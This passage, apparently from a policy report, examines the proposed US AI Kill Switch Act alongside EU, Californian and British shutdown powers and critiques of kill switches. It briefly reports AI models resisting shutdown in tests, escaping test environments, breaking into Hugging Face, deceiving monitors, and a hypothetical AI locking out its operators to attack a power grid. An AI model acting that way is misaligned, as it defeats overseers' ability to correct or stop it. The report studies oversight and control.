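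The public might learn little about any of this. Under the bill, federal, state and local open-records laws wouldn't apply to nonpublic information that companies submit. The Secretary's report to Congress would have to explain the decision and name the company, but the bill doesn't require anyone to publish the report.

### Supporters, developers and the administration

Most of the early support came from groups that campaign for AI safety rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation announced its backing in MacKenzie's *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*, and its president, Brad Carson, called the bill a "commonsense safeguard". The Alliance for Secure AI and the AI Policy Network also endorsed it. Mark Beall, the AI Policy Network's president, made a business case for the bill, predicting that developers who can shut down their agents will "ship faster" and win customers from those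 who can't.

ControlAI campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI. Its US executive director, Connor Leahy, called the bill "a great step in the right direction" and said that more work is needed to address the risk of human extinction from superintelligence. That is a fair assessment, because the bill would apply to systems that companies already offer and would not stop anyone from building a more dangerous one.

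The press release also quotes Hamza Chaudhry, who works on AI and national security at the Future of Life Institute (FLI). It lists "AI and National Security Lead" as a supporting organization, but this appears to be Chaudhry's job title. BBC's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026) repeated the name as though it were a group.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic immediately answered the BBC's request for comment, and neither appears to have taken a public position on the bill since. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had told the BBC in June that the AI industry "has a gas pedal, but it doesn't have a brake pedal". He was asking for more government policy on controlling AI development, which is broader than shutting down a finished product. Some of the developers' employees went further than their employers. *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for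 a kill switch* (2026), an op-ed on Lieu's website, reports that more than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Meta and other companies signed a statement in early August asking the federal government to help build the tools to "deliberately pace" AI development.

The administration responded cautiously. On the day the sponsors introduced the bill, a White House official said that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, was monitoring the OpenAI incident. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reports no White House position on the bill. In August the White House met AI companies to discuss a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber capabilities of new models.

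The bill's name may make the State Department less receptive to it. Foreign governments had become wary of Washington's apparent control over the AI models their countries use. According to Politico, news broke the day before the bill was introduced that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked US diplomats to push back on talk of an American "kill switch". H.R. 9917 would give the government that power by law, at least over the models it covers.

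Opponents organized more slowly. At the end of August, O'Grady (2026) urged Congress in *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* to reject the bill, arguing that it would endanger critical infrastructure.

### Prospects in December 2026

At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted to pass it in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January, and told Bloomberg Government on November 9 that this "can be done". On November 18 House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus, their fourth-highest post in the House. But he takes up the job in January, and until then Republicans control the committee and the floor.

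Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has a separate bill for a kill switch that companies, not the government, would control. It therefore includes a duty on developers similar to H.R. 9917's, but not the government's power to give orders. Kennedy planned in September to seek unanimous consent, a procedure that passes a bill if no senator objects. He thought his idea was the only one with a chance in the near term. He told Everett and Gold that an AI bill would be impossible before the midterm elections and probably during the lame-duck session that follows (*Congress' AI safety window is closing*, 2026). His bill does not appear to have become law.

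If H.R. 9917 has not passed when this Congress ends, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Conditions would be better then, because Democrats will hold majorities in both chambers from January, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), and Moran is helping to launch a bipartisan House caucus on AI safety. But Thomas Massie, a departing Republican from Kentucky, wrote in an X post quoted by Newsweek that he doubts Congress will "ever bite the hand that feeds it", because technology companies fund politicians.

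A dispute over state law could slow the Kill Switch Act down. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have a larger bill on frontier AI, the FRONTIER Act, which as introduced would bar states from adding certain obligations. Lieu accepts federal rules that set a minimum, but Broadband Breakfast reports that he would reject a bill that treats them as a maximum. In November Trahan outlined a version that would keep more protective state laws, though she had not yet published its text. The Kill Switch Act has no clause that overrides state AI laws, so Congress could pass it without resolving this dispute. If its sponsors attached it to a broader AI package to gain votes, they would probably have to settle the dispute first.

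Even if Democrats controlled both chambers, they would need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. A Republican co-sponsor helps with either. Trump's own Homeland Security secretary would be the first to hold the power, which might make the bill more attractive to the White House but less attractive to some of the Democrats whose votes it would need.

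## Other government powers to stop an AI model, in force and proposed

The AI Kill Switch Act would let one official order a developer to stop a model that is already running. Governments could also stop a company from selling a model, forbid it from building the next one, or close the data center where a model runs. The European Union already has the power to stop sales. In the United States and Britain, most such powers are only proposed, and California's governor vetoed one proposal in 2024.

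| Law or proposal | Who could act | Against whom | On what ground | What would stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 (in force) | European Commission | Providers of general-purpose AI models | "Where necessary and appropriate" | Sale and use in the EU |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | The developer, or a court if the state sued | Developers of the costliest models | Mostly the developer's own safety plan | Training and running |
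| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (announced) | A new federal agency | Anyone who builds or deploys such a system | What the system is capable of | Development and deployment |
| UK amendment NC12 (proposed) | A government minister | Data centers | An AI emergency | Running systems |

### The European Union's power to withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act has rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of work, such as helping to pay invoices and draft quotes. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises the providers through its AI Office and has been able to enforce the rules since August 2, 2026.

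According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, the Commission may request a provider to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems in general. Withdrawal means keeping a product from reaching more customers, and recall can include disabling a product that customers already use. For a hosted model, a recall would presumably mean refusing requests that come from the EU.

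If the clerk's company had offices in Lyon and Chicago, a recall would stop her agent in Lyon while the same agent kept working in Chicago. The provider could also keep training the model's successor. Some providers might withdraw the model everywhere, as Anthropic did after the June export directive, but a customer's country is usually easier to check than a user's nationality.

### How fast the Commission could act

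*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers that the law's drafters meant the AI Office to use in order. The office can demand documents from a provider, then evaluate the model, with access to the source code if necessary, and then request measures such as a recall. Using all three would probably take months.

In an emergency, the Commission may be able to request a recall without first evaluating the model. Article 93 requires a completed evaluation before the Commission can request measures to reduce a risk, but it doesn't set that condition for a withdrawal or recall. A preliminary dialogue with the provider is also optional. However, the provider might later argue in court that a recall without an evaluation wasn't "appropriate".

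Providers also have a right to be heard. A passage in the Act's introduction gives them the procedural rights in a 2019 EU regulation on product checks (Springlex, 2024, unofficial edition). That regulation normally gives a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts, with an exception for urgent cases. If the Commission learned on a Monday that a model was helping attackers break into power companies, it could use the exception to request a recall that day instead of two weeks later.

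If the provider refused, the Commission could fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but couldn't switch the model off itself. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, Christoph puts the maximum fine at more than €9 billion. A developer that defied an order under the AI Kill Switch Act would reach $9 billion in penalties after about 450 days at the bill's top rate.

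The threat of such a large fine might persuade a provider to comply at once. But the fine, like the bill's penalties, would come too late for an emergency, because the Commission must first present its preliminary findings and hear the company's response. Christoph compares this with the Commission's record under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. The Commission opened a case against X within months, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. The team that handled those cases was also larger and had years of experience in competition law. The AI Office's unit for the riskiest models is small, and a report by Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

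A provider might settle the matter faster by promising a remedy during the dialogue, such as disabling the model's ability to find flaws in other companies' software. The Commission could make that promise binding and close the case, leaving the model on the market without that ability. This only works if the Commission trusts that the remedy is sufficient, which is hard to judge quickly with so few evaluators.

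Article 93 therefore works much like a product recall, the comparison Lieu makes for his own bill. It suits a provider that cooperates, or a danger that builds over weeks. Unlike the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, it doesn't require providers to build and maintain a way to shut a model down. The Commission does not appear to have requested a withdrawal, although Bloomberg reported on December 4 that it planned formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI.

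### State laws, and the shutdown duty California rejected

Three US states have laws on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, and none of these laws appears to require a kill switch. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, a first for a state law according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

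SB 53 could lead to a shutdown indirectly. A large developer's framework has to explain how the developer will respond to a critical safety incident, and the developer has to follow the framework or risk a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If a developer had promised in its framework to suspend a model that deceived its monitors, California could penalize the developer for leaving that model on. But the developer writes the framework, so it can avoid this obligation by not making the promise.

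California's legislature passed a much more direct rule, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training began, the developer would have needed a way to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant halting the training and every copy of the model under the developer's control. The requirement would not have covered copies that other people had downloaded. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would also have needed a way to cut off customers who were training or running such models.

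The bill left the decision to shut down a model mainly to its developer. The developer's safety plan had to describe when it would shut the model down and take account of the risk to critical infrastructure. No state official could have ordered a shutdown directly. The Attorney General could have sued and asked a judge for an order, but only after certain kinds of harm or when there was an imminent threat to public safety.

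Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He objected that the bill selected models by cost and size, when smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used somewhere risky, such as a power grid, or only for routine work. He warned that regulating only the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security". He did not object specifically to the shutdown requirement in his veto message. His criticism of the threshold applies equally to the one in the AI Kill Switch Act, though CISA could revise that one.

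A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by state senator Scott Wiener. The new bill left out the shutdown requirement but still required developers to write safety plans, this time for publication.

### Banning superintelligence instead of switching it off

Some politicians want to stop companies from building dangerous systems rather than switch them off later. On September 3, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

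The bill would also pause the development of "advanced" AI until a new cabinet-level agency had written safety rules and a process for reviewing models. The pause alone would not affect models already in use. Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* argues that the companies have promised something similar. Meta said it would "stop development" if its technology became too dangerous to operate safely, and OpenAI and Anthropic made similar commitments. Sanders said in September that none had taken meaningful steps to keep those promises.

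A person who broke or evaded the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company that did so would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means that the government dissolves it.

How much the ban would stop depends on its definition of superintelligence, and its sponsors, Sanders and Casar, have published two. Their press release refers to systems that "surpass human intelligence". Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sets a lower threshold. It covers systems that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, systems that someone could easily modify to do so, and systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

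The lower bar might already cover models on sale. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released a model called Astra, which its president, Greg Brockman, said could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common name for AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. If the agency agreed, the ban on deployment would require OpenAI to take Astra offline even if the model had never caused an incident.

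The agency would then "supervise the destruction" of the system, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act would have the developer preserve the weights. Destroying the weights would prevent anyone from restarting the model, but it would also erase evidence and make a mistaken decision irreversible. The summary doesn't explain how the agency would check that no copies survived.

The two documents also treat resistance to shutdown differently. In the press release, the ban covers any system that can subvert shutdown commands. The summary instead describes this as a "dangerous capability" that the agency would help remove, so the developer might be able to repair the model and keep it. The final text will need to adopt one approach or the other, since some models already resist shutdown in researchers' tests. In September the sponsors described the bill as forthcoming, and it does not appear to have a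 number yet.

Other bills in Congress would do less. Common Dreams contrasts the ban with the Stop Rogue AI Act, which Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced on the same day. That bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish voluntary guidelines on deploying AI agents safely. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from March, concerns the construction of data centers and would leave existing models running.

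### What polls show about support for a pause

Sanders and Casar have some public support for at least half of their plan. In a Politico poll from September 2026, half of US adults said AI development should pause. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) reports that six in ten also saw at least a moderate risk that AI would "someday destroy humanity". *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026), apparently about the same poll, puts that figure at about two-thirds.

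Other polls suggest that the difference between a pause and a permanent ban matters to voters. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In an October AP-NORC poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast and eight in ten wanted it to stay under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). The same poll found little confidence in either party to manage AI, so voters who want human control may still be uneasy about giving a politician a kill switch.

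### Britain's kill switch amendments

In Britain, the proposals closest to a government kill switch are amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which sets security rules for essential services. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed emergency powers that he called a "vital safety net" (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). He wanted the government to use them only as a last resort, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*.

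Labour MP *Alex Sobel's amendment*, known as NC12, would allow the responsible minister to order the shutdown of data centers, or of AI systems in them, during an "AI security or operational emergency". Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes the target as a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security. ControlAI, which also welcomed Lieu's bill, worked with Sobel on the text. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* counts more than ten MPs from several parties as supporters.

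Unlike Lieu's bill, which acts on the company that developed a model, Sobel's amendment would act on the machines that run it. A minister could stop a model in a British data center without its developer's cooperation, which would help if the developer were abroad or had published the weights. But closing a whole data center might also cut off a hospital's records or a bank's website. The narrower option covers AI systems "used or deployed by a data centre", which, read literally, might exclude a model run by a customer who only rents the servers. Even if the bill passed, the power would not exist until ministers created it through regulations.

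The British government rejected the idea on September 11. The Cabinet Office said Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*). A spokesperson told the BBC that blocking a model in Britain would not prevent people from developing or misusing it elsewhere. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) also quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks an emergency block "will do little to protect you" from superintelligent systems built in the United States.

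Both objections are sound when the model runs abroad, but weaker when it runs on British servers, because switching it off there would at least stop those copies. A British power could be worth having without solving the whole problem, but it would have to do enough good to justify the risk of closing a data center by mistake. Sanders and Casar try to address the same difficulty by directing the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence. Parliament could still adopt a kill switch over the government's objections, but this is unlikely.

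On October 19 the government proposed its own amendment on AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes its purpose as understanding how AI security incidents happen and preventing repeats. Detailed rules would follow after consultation. Smith (2026) is more critical in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, writing that if a British energy company relied on an American model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier. The government could then inspect the developer, require tests and impose sanctions for refusal. The inspections and tests might give ministers a reason to act against a model, but neither account describes a power to shut it down.

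Smith worries that such rules will make developers slower to offer their models in Britain. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain, and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. A shutdown power might make developers more reluctant, though they would probably mind routine inspections more than a power that ministers expected never to use.

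### Burnham's call for human control

On November 30, 11 weeks after his government rejected the kill switch, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must remain in control of AI. He quoted a warning from the UK's AI Security Institute that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four principles for an international agreement, which Burnham hopes to reach while Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

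The first principle is the closest to a kill switch. It is that AI should do what people want, and that "we can tell when it is going wrong and step in". Burnham calls this "control at every level" in the transcript that the MP Liam Byrne published (Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The other principles concern openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and beneficial use.

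Burnham's statement doesn't propose a shutdown power. It doesn't specify who would step in, whether a developer could refuse, or whether stepping in means stopping a model, correcting it or only warning the public. He did promise to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, but his office says it would toughen security rules for essential services and data centers and require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Those details may show whether Burnham expects developers to be able to shut their models down.

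## The case against relying on kill switches

Burnham promises that people can step in when AI goes wrong, but this requires someone to have the authority to act and to be right about the danger. Critics doubt that current proposals ensure either. They also argue that a kill switch would be harder to build than its name suggests, and that having one may lead people to take risks they would otherwise refuse.

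### Who decides, what stops and when

Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier, writing for the legal publication Lawfare in October 2026, argue that lawmakers who want AI kill switches have left it "dangerously unclear" who would use the switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified.

Each proposal names someone to give the order, but the number of proposals is growing. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) links to others, including a bill from Representative Thomas Kean and a September 18 executive order from Governor Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047 two years earlier. A developer could receive an order from Homeland Security to suspend a single capability and, on the same day, a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to shut down the whole model.

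What to shut off depends on the incident. If criminals are misusing a hosted model, the provider can block their accounts. If an agent has escaped a test environment unnoticed, several companies may have to act together. The developer may not control the best measure for stopping an incident. Feldgoise and colleagues, who work with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, advise officials to work out where the incident comes from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption and who controls that measure.

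The June directive against Anthropic shows how hard it can be to agree on when a shutdown is justified. Amazon's security researchers had reportedly found a way around the safeguards of Fable 5. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, describes two conflicting accounts of how serious this was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the method could help make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the tester had found a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models shared.

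The shutdown was a large overreaction if Anthropic was right, but if Sacks was right, leaving the model on was reckless. According to the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, a security researcher who reviewed the findings sided with Anthropic and said the testers were "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI". That is one person's judgment, but the government published no finding of its own.

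The best reply to Klaassen and Frazier is that governments will improvise if nobody settles these questions in advance. Rozenshtein, a law professor, concludes that Congress should write a framework with real standards and a defined process. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for something similar days before the letter arrived: government power to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protections against political favoritism.

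H.R. 9917 would supply some of that process, but it amends the Homeland Security Act and does not change export law. If the Secretary of Homeland Security could not show that a covered incident had occurred, the Commerce Department could still send another letter under export law.

### Courts and political misuse

A court can strike down an unlawful order, but perhaps not before it does damage. The legal basis for the June directive was weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including Russia and China, yet restricted foreign nationals from all countries. Export law also controls the "release" of technology, and a customer who sends a prompt to a hosted model never receives its weights or source code. Rozenshtein found the government's authority "plausible" on June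 15, but Bloomberg did not publish the letter until the next day.

Legion LegalTech, a company that used Anthropic's models, sued on June 23, saying the shutdown had done "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Although that is a litigant's description, a small company that has built its product on one model could plausibly fail within weeks of losing it. Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on June 30, and Legion then dropped the case, as its law firm, Spencer Fane, confirms in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The suit therefore never settled whether the order was lawful.

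In another dispute, the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March after the company sought limits on how the military used its models. In April an appeals court declined to pause the label, weighing "financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military purchases during a conflict, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that a district judge, Rita Lin, ruled the label unlawful in late August, writing that national security "is not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". She noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after declaring it a danger.

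Anthropic won that ruling about five months after the Pentagon applied the label. Courts might hear a challenge to a shutdown sooner, because a shutdown would hurt every customer, not just the company. But the government would say that lives were at risk, and few judges would want to switch a model back on while that was in dispute.

Lin's ruling gives a concrete reason to worry about political misuse. The evidence that the June directive was political misuse is more mixed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the directive, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict models with comparable cyber abilities. But the warning came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who said the administration had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release.

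H.R. 9917 would not prevent selective enforcement. Prompt injection, which might count as a covered incident, probably happens to the customers of every large provider. A Secretary who disliked one developer could therefore act on an incident at that company and ignore the same kind of incident at a rival. The requirement that orders be proportionate would limit how far the Secretary could go, if a court enforced it in time.

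Company kill switches raise fewer of these questions, since a company that stops its own agents mostly hurts itself. It has obligations to suppliers and customers who depend on those agents, but contracts already cover late payments and missed deliveries.

### One button for many data centers

A factory's emergency switch cuts power to every machine in the building, but Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, told Scientific American that the AI version is "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality". Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* also quotes Dylan Baker, a research engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, who thinks the metaphor is misleading because so many technologies depend on one another that it is "reductive" to speak of a single switch.

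The objection is right about the machinery, but a provider can cut off a hosted model by refusing customers' requests, without visiting any of the dozens of data centers where it may run. Anthropic did this after the Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. Within hours, the company had cut off two models for every customer in the world.

Anthropic was cooperating, however, and its systems were working normally. An op-ed from July imagines a case where neither is true, in which an AI changes the passwords on its own servers, locks out the people who run it, and attacks the power grid. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) rejects such scenarios as a basis for law, arguing that "good science fiction makes for bad policy". But eight days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, which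 made the premise less far-fetched than it once would have been.

A developer locked out of its own software can only shut it down physically. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, calls a local cutoff technically trivial: "You literally unplug a cable." He thinks local action could have been enough for the incidents so far, but he describes a global cutoff as almost impossible.

Cutting a model's power is also harder for a government than for the data center's owner. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines whether US authorities could stop a model this way, and concludes that neither federal nor state officials could do it both quickly and lawfully. If the companies involved refused to act, officials would probably have to go through the courts. Even then, cutting the power might not work, because data centers have backup power. In two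 recent events, backup power kept data centers running after they lost their connection to the grid.

To disconnect a data center from the internet, officials would need to reach every private company that carries its traffic, and one missed connection could keep the model online. Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals for focusing on who should decide and neglecting how to carry out the decision. Klaassen and Frazier make nearly the opposite complaint, and a workable law would have to address both.

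Nitzberg suggests building the control into the chips. Each data-center chip would need to receive a message from the authorities every minute, and would stop working if the message didn't come. The authorities could then shut down thousands of machines by withholding the message, instead of having to send each one an order. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed a related idea in 2024, in which chips would need a valid license to run.

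Such a chip would solve the problem of many data centers by making them all depend on the office that sends the messages. If that office lost its network connection for two minutes, every chip would stop, including those in hospitals' systems. The designers could allow a longer gap between messages, perhaps a day, but then a deliberate shutdown would also take up to a day. An attacker who could block the messages could also shut down the chips.

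### What a mistaken shutdown could cost

CrowdStrike has shown how much damage one central mistake can do. On July 19, 2024, it sent a routine update to its sensor, the same program that Falcon Guardian now uses to watch agents. The update's new rules for detecting attacks referred to 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20, so the sensor tried to read memory beyond the end of its list. Because the sensor runs at the deepest level of Windows, the error crashed the whole computer.

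CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then, Microsoft estimated, it had crashed 8.5 million Windows devices. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals. Many of the machines could not download a correction because they crashed again each time they restarted. Technicians had to delete the faulty file, often by hand and one machine at a time. CrowdStrike reported on July 29, ten days after the crash, that about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online. Parametrix, a company that analyzes risks for insurers, put the direct losses of the Fortune 500 at $5.4 billion, not counting Microsoft. Delta Air Lines said it had lost $500 million.

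The outage caused by CrowdStrike's faulty update shows that a kill switch could stop many companies' machines within minutes and that restarting them could take days. CrowdStrike later said it would release such updates in stages, so that a fault would appear on a few machines first. Staging suits an emergency stop less well, because the stop loses much of its value if most agents keep running while it is tested on the first few.

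The comparison is unfair to the AI Kill Switch in other ways. CrowdStrike pushed the 2024 update to all its customers, whereas each customer decides when to use the kill switch and on which models. A block at the gateway also leaves the laptop working, and an administrator can lift it without touching the machine. The clerk could still log in to the bank and pay her suppliers herself. A faulty CrowdStrike update to the gateway software would be a closer parallel, since many companies might then lose their models at once without anyone using the kill switch.

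Even a single company can seriously harm itself with a kill switch. Компьютерное Обозрение warns that a false alarm about an agent that runs payments or logistics could halt the whole business, and that the switch itself could become a source of failure. Suppose the clerk's company shuts down all 200 of its agents for a day because one seems to be paying a thief. If each agent does $300 worth of work a day, the company loses $60,000 worth of work to stop payments that may have totaled much less.

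A government order resembles the events of July 2024 more closely, because one decision can affect every customer. Ordinary outages of AI services give some idea of the effect. On June 10, 2025, a routine operating system update disconnected many of OpenAI's servers from the network. ChatGPT and the service that connects other companies' products to OpenAI's models returned errors for much of the day. Customers could wait out that failure, but the June 2026 shutdown lasted 18 days, and for most of that time nobody could tell them when it would end.

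Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the harm also outlasts the shutdown. A company that has lost an American model without warning may choose a cheaper Chinese one next time, even if it is slightly less capable. CEPA, a think tank that works on relations between the United States and Europe, found that the directive, which was meant to stop attackers, hurt the people who defend computer systems and angered Europeans. Neither source estimates the losses, but both describe harm that would not have appeared in the government's own accounts.

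Many companies would not know in advance that a shutdown could affect them. An interviewee in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* says that large companies don't always know when their suppliers turn on AI features. The clerk's company might have no contract with the provider of a suspended model and then discover that its payroll service had been using the model to check timesheets. H.R. 9917 requires notice, but a company that uses a model only through a supplier would probably depend on that supplier to pass the notice on.

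Supporters reply that an official who waits for certainty may leave a dangerous model running, harming people who never agreed to bear that risk. This is a good reason to accept some false alarms. How many to accept depends on how much harm each one does, so narrow and reversible measures are more valuable than a switch that can only turn everything off.

### A switch as a reason to take more risk

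To a skeptic, the danger of a kill switch is that companies may hand over work they would never have given to an agent they couldn't stop. Supporters present the willingness to deploy agents more widely as a benefit. When George Kurtz launched CrowdStrike's switch, he told customers that deploying agents with an emergency shutdown lets them keep control. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network makes a similar case for H.R. 9917, saying he expects developers with shutdown controls to enter higher-stakes markets, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

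A made-up example shows how a working switch could leave a company worse off. Suppose the clerk's agent only drafts payments, and a person sends them. It fails about once a year, and each failure costs $10,000. The company then buys a kill switch and lets the agent send payments itself. Each failure would now cost $100,000 without the switch and $40,000 with it. If the agent still fails about once a year, the company expects to lose $40,000 a year, four times as much as before, even though the switch cuts the loss from each failure by 60%.

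That may still be a sensible decision. If the agent saves $80,000 a year in staff time, the savings more than cover the extra $30,000. People drive faster with good brakes, but few would give them up. The argument is weaker for the developer of a powerful model, which would collect the income from a riskier deployment while strangers bore much of the harm. It also fails for harm that happens before anyone can react or that can't be undone.

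Relying on a kill switch also assumes that someone will be willing to use it. Vermeer told Hall that companies have little incentive to use one even where it is easy to build, since a shutdown would lose them money and customers. An employee who stops all payments will have to explain the decision, especially if nothing was wrong. Waiting will often turn out to have been right, because most alarms are false.

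OpenAI has tried to reverse that incentive since the Hugging Face incident. When its monitoring system flags apparently dangerous activity by an agent, responders must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, according to Axios. Because pausing is the default, responders don't need courage to do it. The rule is easiest to follow for OpenAI's own research agents, because delaying them affects only OpenAI. It would be much harder to apply to a model that millions of customers were using.

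No one appears to have measured whether kill switches make companies bolder with AI agents. A company can limit any such effect by asking, before it gives an agent a new power, what would happen if the switch failed. The switch is a reasonable safeguard if the result would be a few late invoices, but if the agent could empty the company's bank account, the company should require a person to approve large payments whether or not it has a switch.

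### Which safeguards would help

Throttling a model by mistake does less harm than shutting it down by mistake, because people can still use it, only more slowly. Throttling works best when harm builds up over many steps, as with the clerk's payments. It would have done little about the danger Sacks described in June, since an attacker may need only one good answer to build a weapon, and a slow model would still give it. Disabling the model's ability to help with hacking would have addressed that danger better, but defenders would have lost that help too.

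Rasser would give officials a graduated set of such measures. They would respond to a narrow flaw in a model's safeguards with a repair and closer monitoring, and would use an emergency order only for an acute threat. A new, independent agency would first spend up to 72 hours checking the claim that such a threat exists. It could then impose a temporary remedy, and would have to issue a full written determination within 30 days. If it missed a deadline, the order would lapse.

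In June, the ladder and the 72-hour check would have mattered more than the time limit. The shutdown lasted 18 days, well within Rasser's 30-day limit, so a mistaken order could have done just as much damage under that limit. But if the agency had found only a narrow flaw, Fable 5 would have stayed on while Anthropic fixed it. A judge could also have tested the written finding, whereas Lutnick's letter, by Anthropic's account, gave no specific details of the security concern.

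All this depends on having enough people to do the checking. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which Rasser would use as the agency's technical core, has about 30 staff. It has completed more than 40 evaluations, but under his plan, an order against a dangerous model could lapse because a backlog made the office miss a deadline. He accepts that risk and puts the burden of proof on the government. Congress could reduce the risk by letting a court extend an order for a few days.

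Automatic expiry is a worse idea inside a company. If the block on the clerk's agent lapsed overnight, the agent might go back to paying the thief. The security team needs a deadline for reviewing the block and a named person to decide whether to lift it.

Requiring a second person's approval guards against a hasty administrator or a criminal who has stolen the administrator's login and wants to shut a company down, but it adds delay. If the colleague takes ten minutes to answer the phone, the clerk's agent will already have finished its remaining payments, which take three minutes. A company could let one administrator throttle agents or stop a single one, but require two to shut down all its AI. If the agent were throttled to one reply a minute, the second person would have about an hour to respond.

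Under H.R. 9917, requiring both the Homeland Security Secretary and the Commerce Secretary to sign an order would catch some mistakes, but it would do less to prevent political misuse, because both serve the same president. Court review is slow, but it matters most for abusive orders because it is the only one of these safeguards the administration doesn't control. Congress could speed it up by requiring the government to defend any order before a judge within, say, a week.

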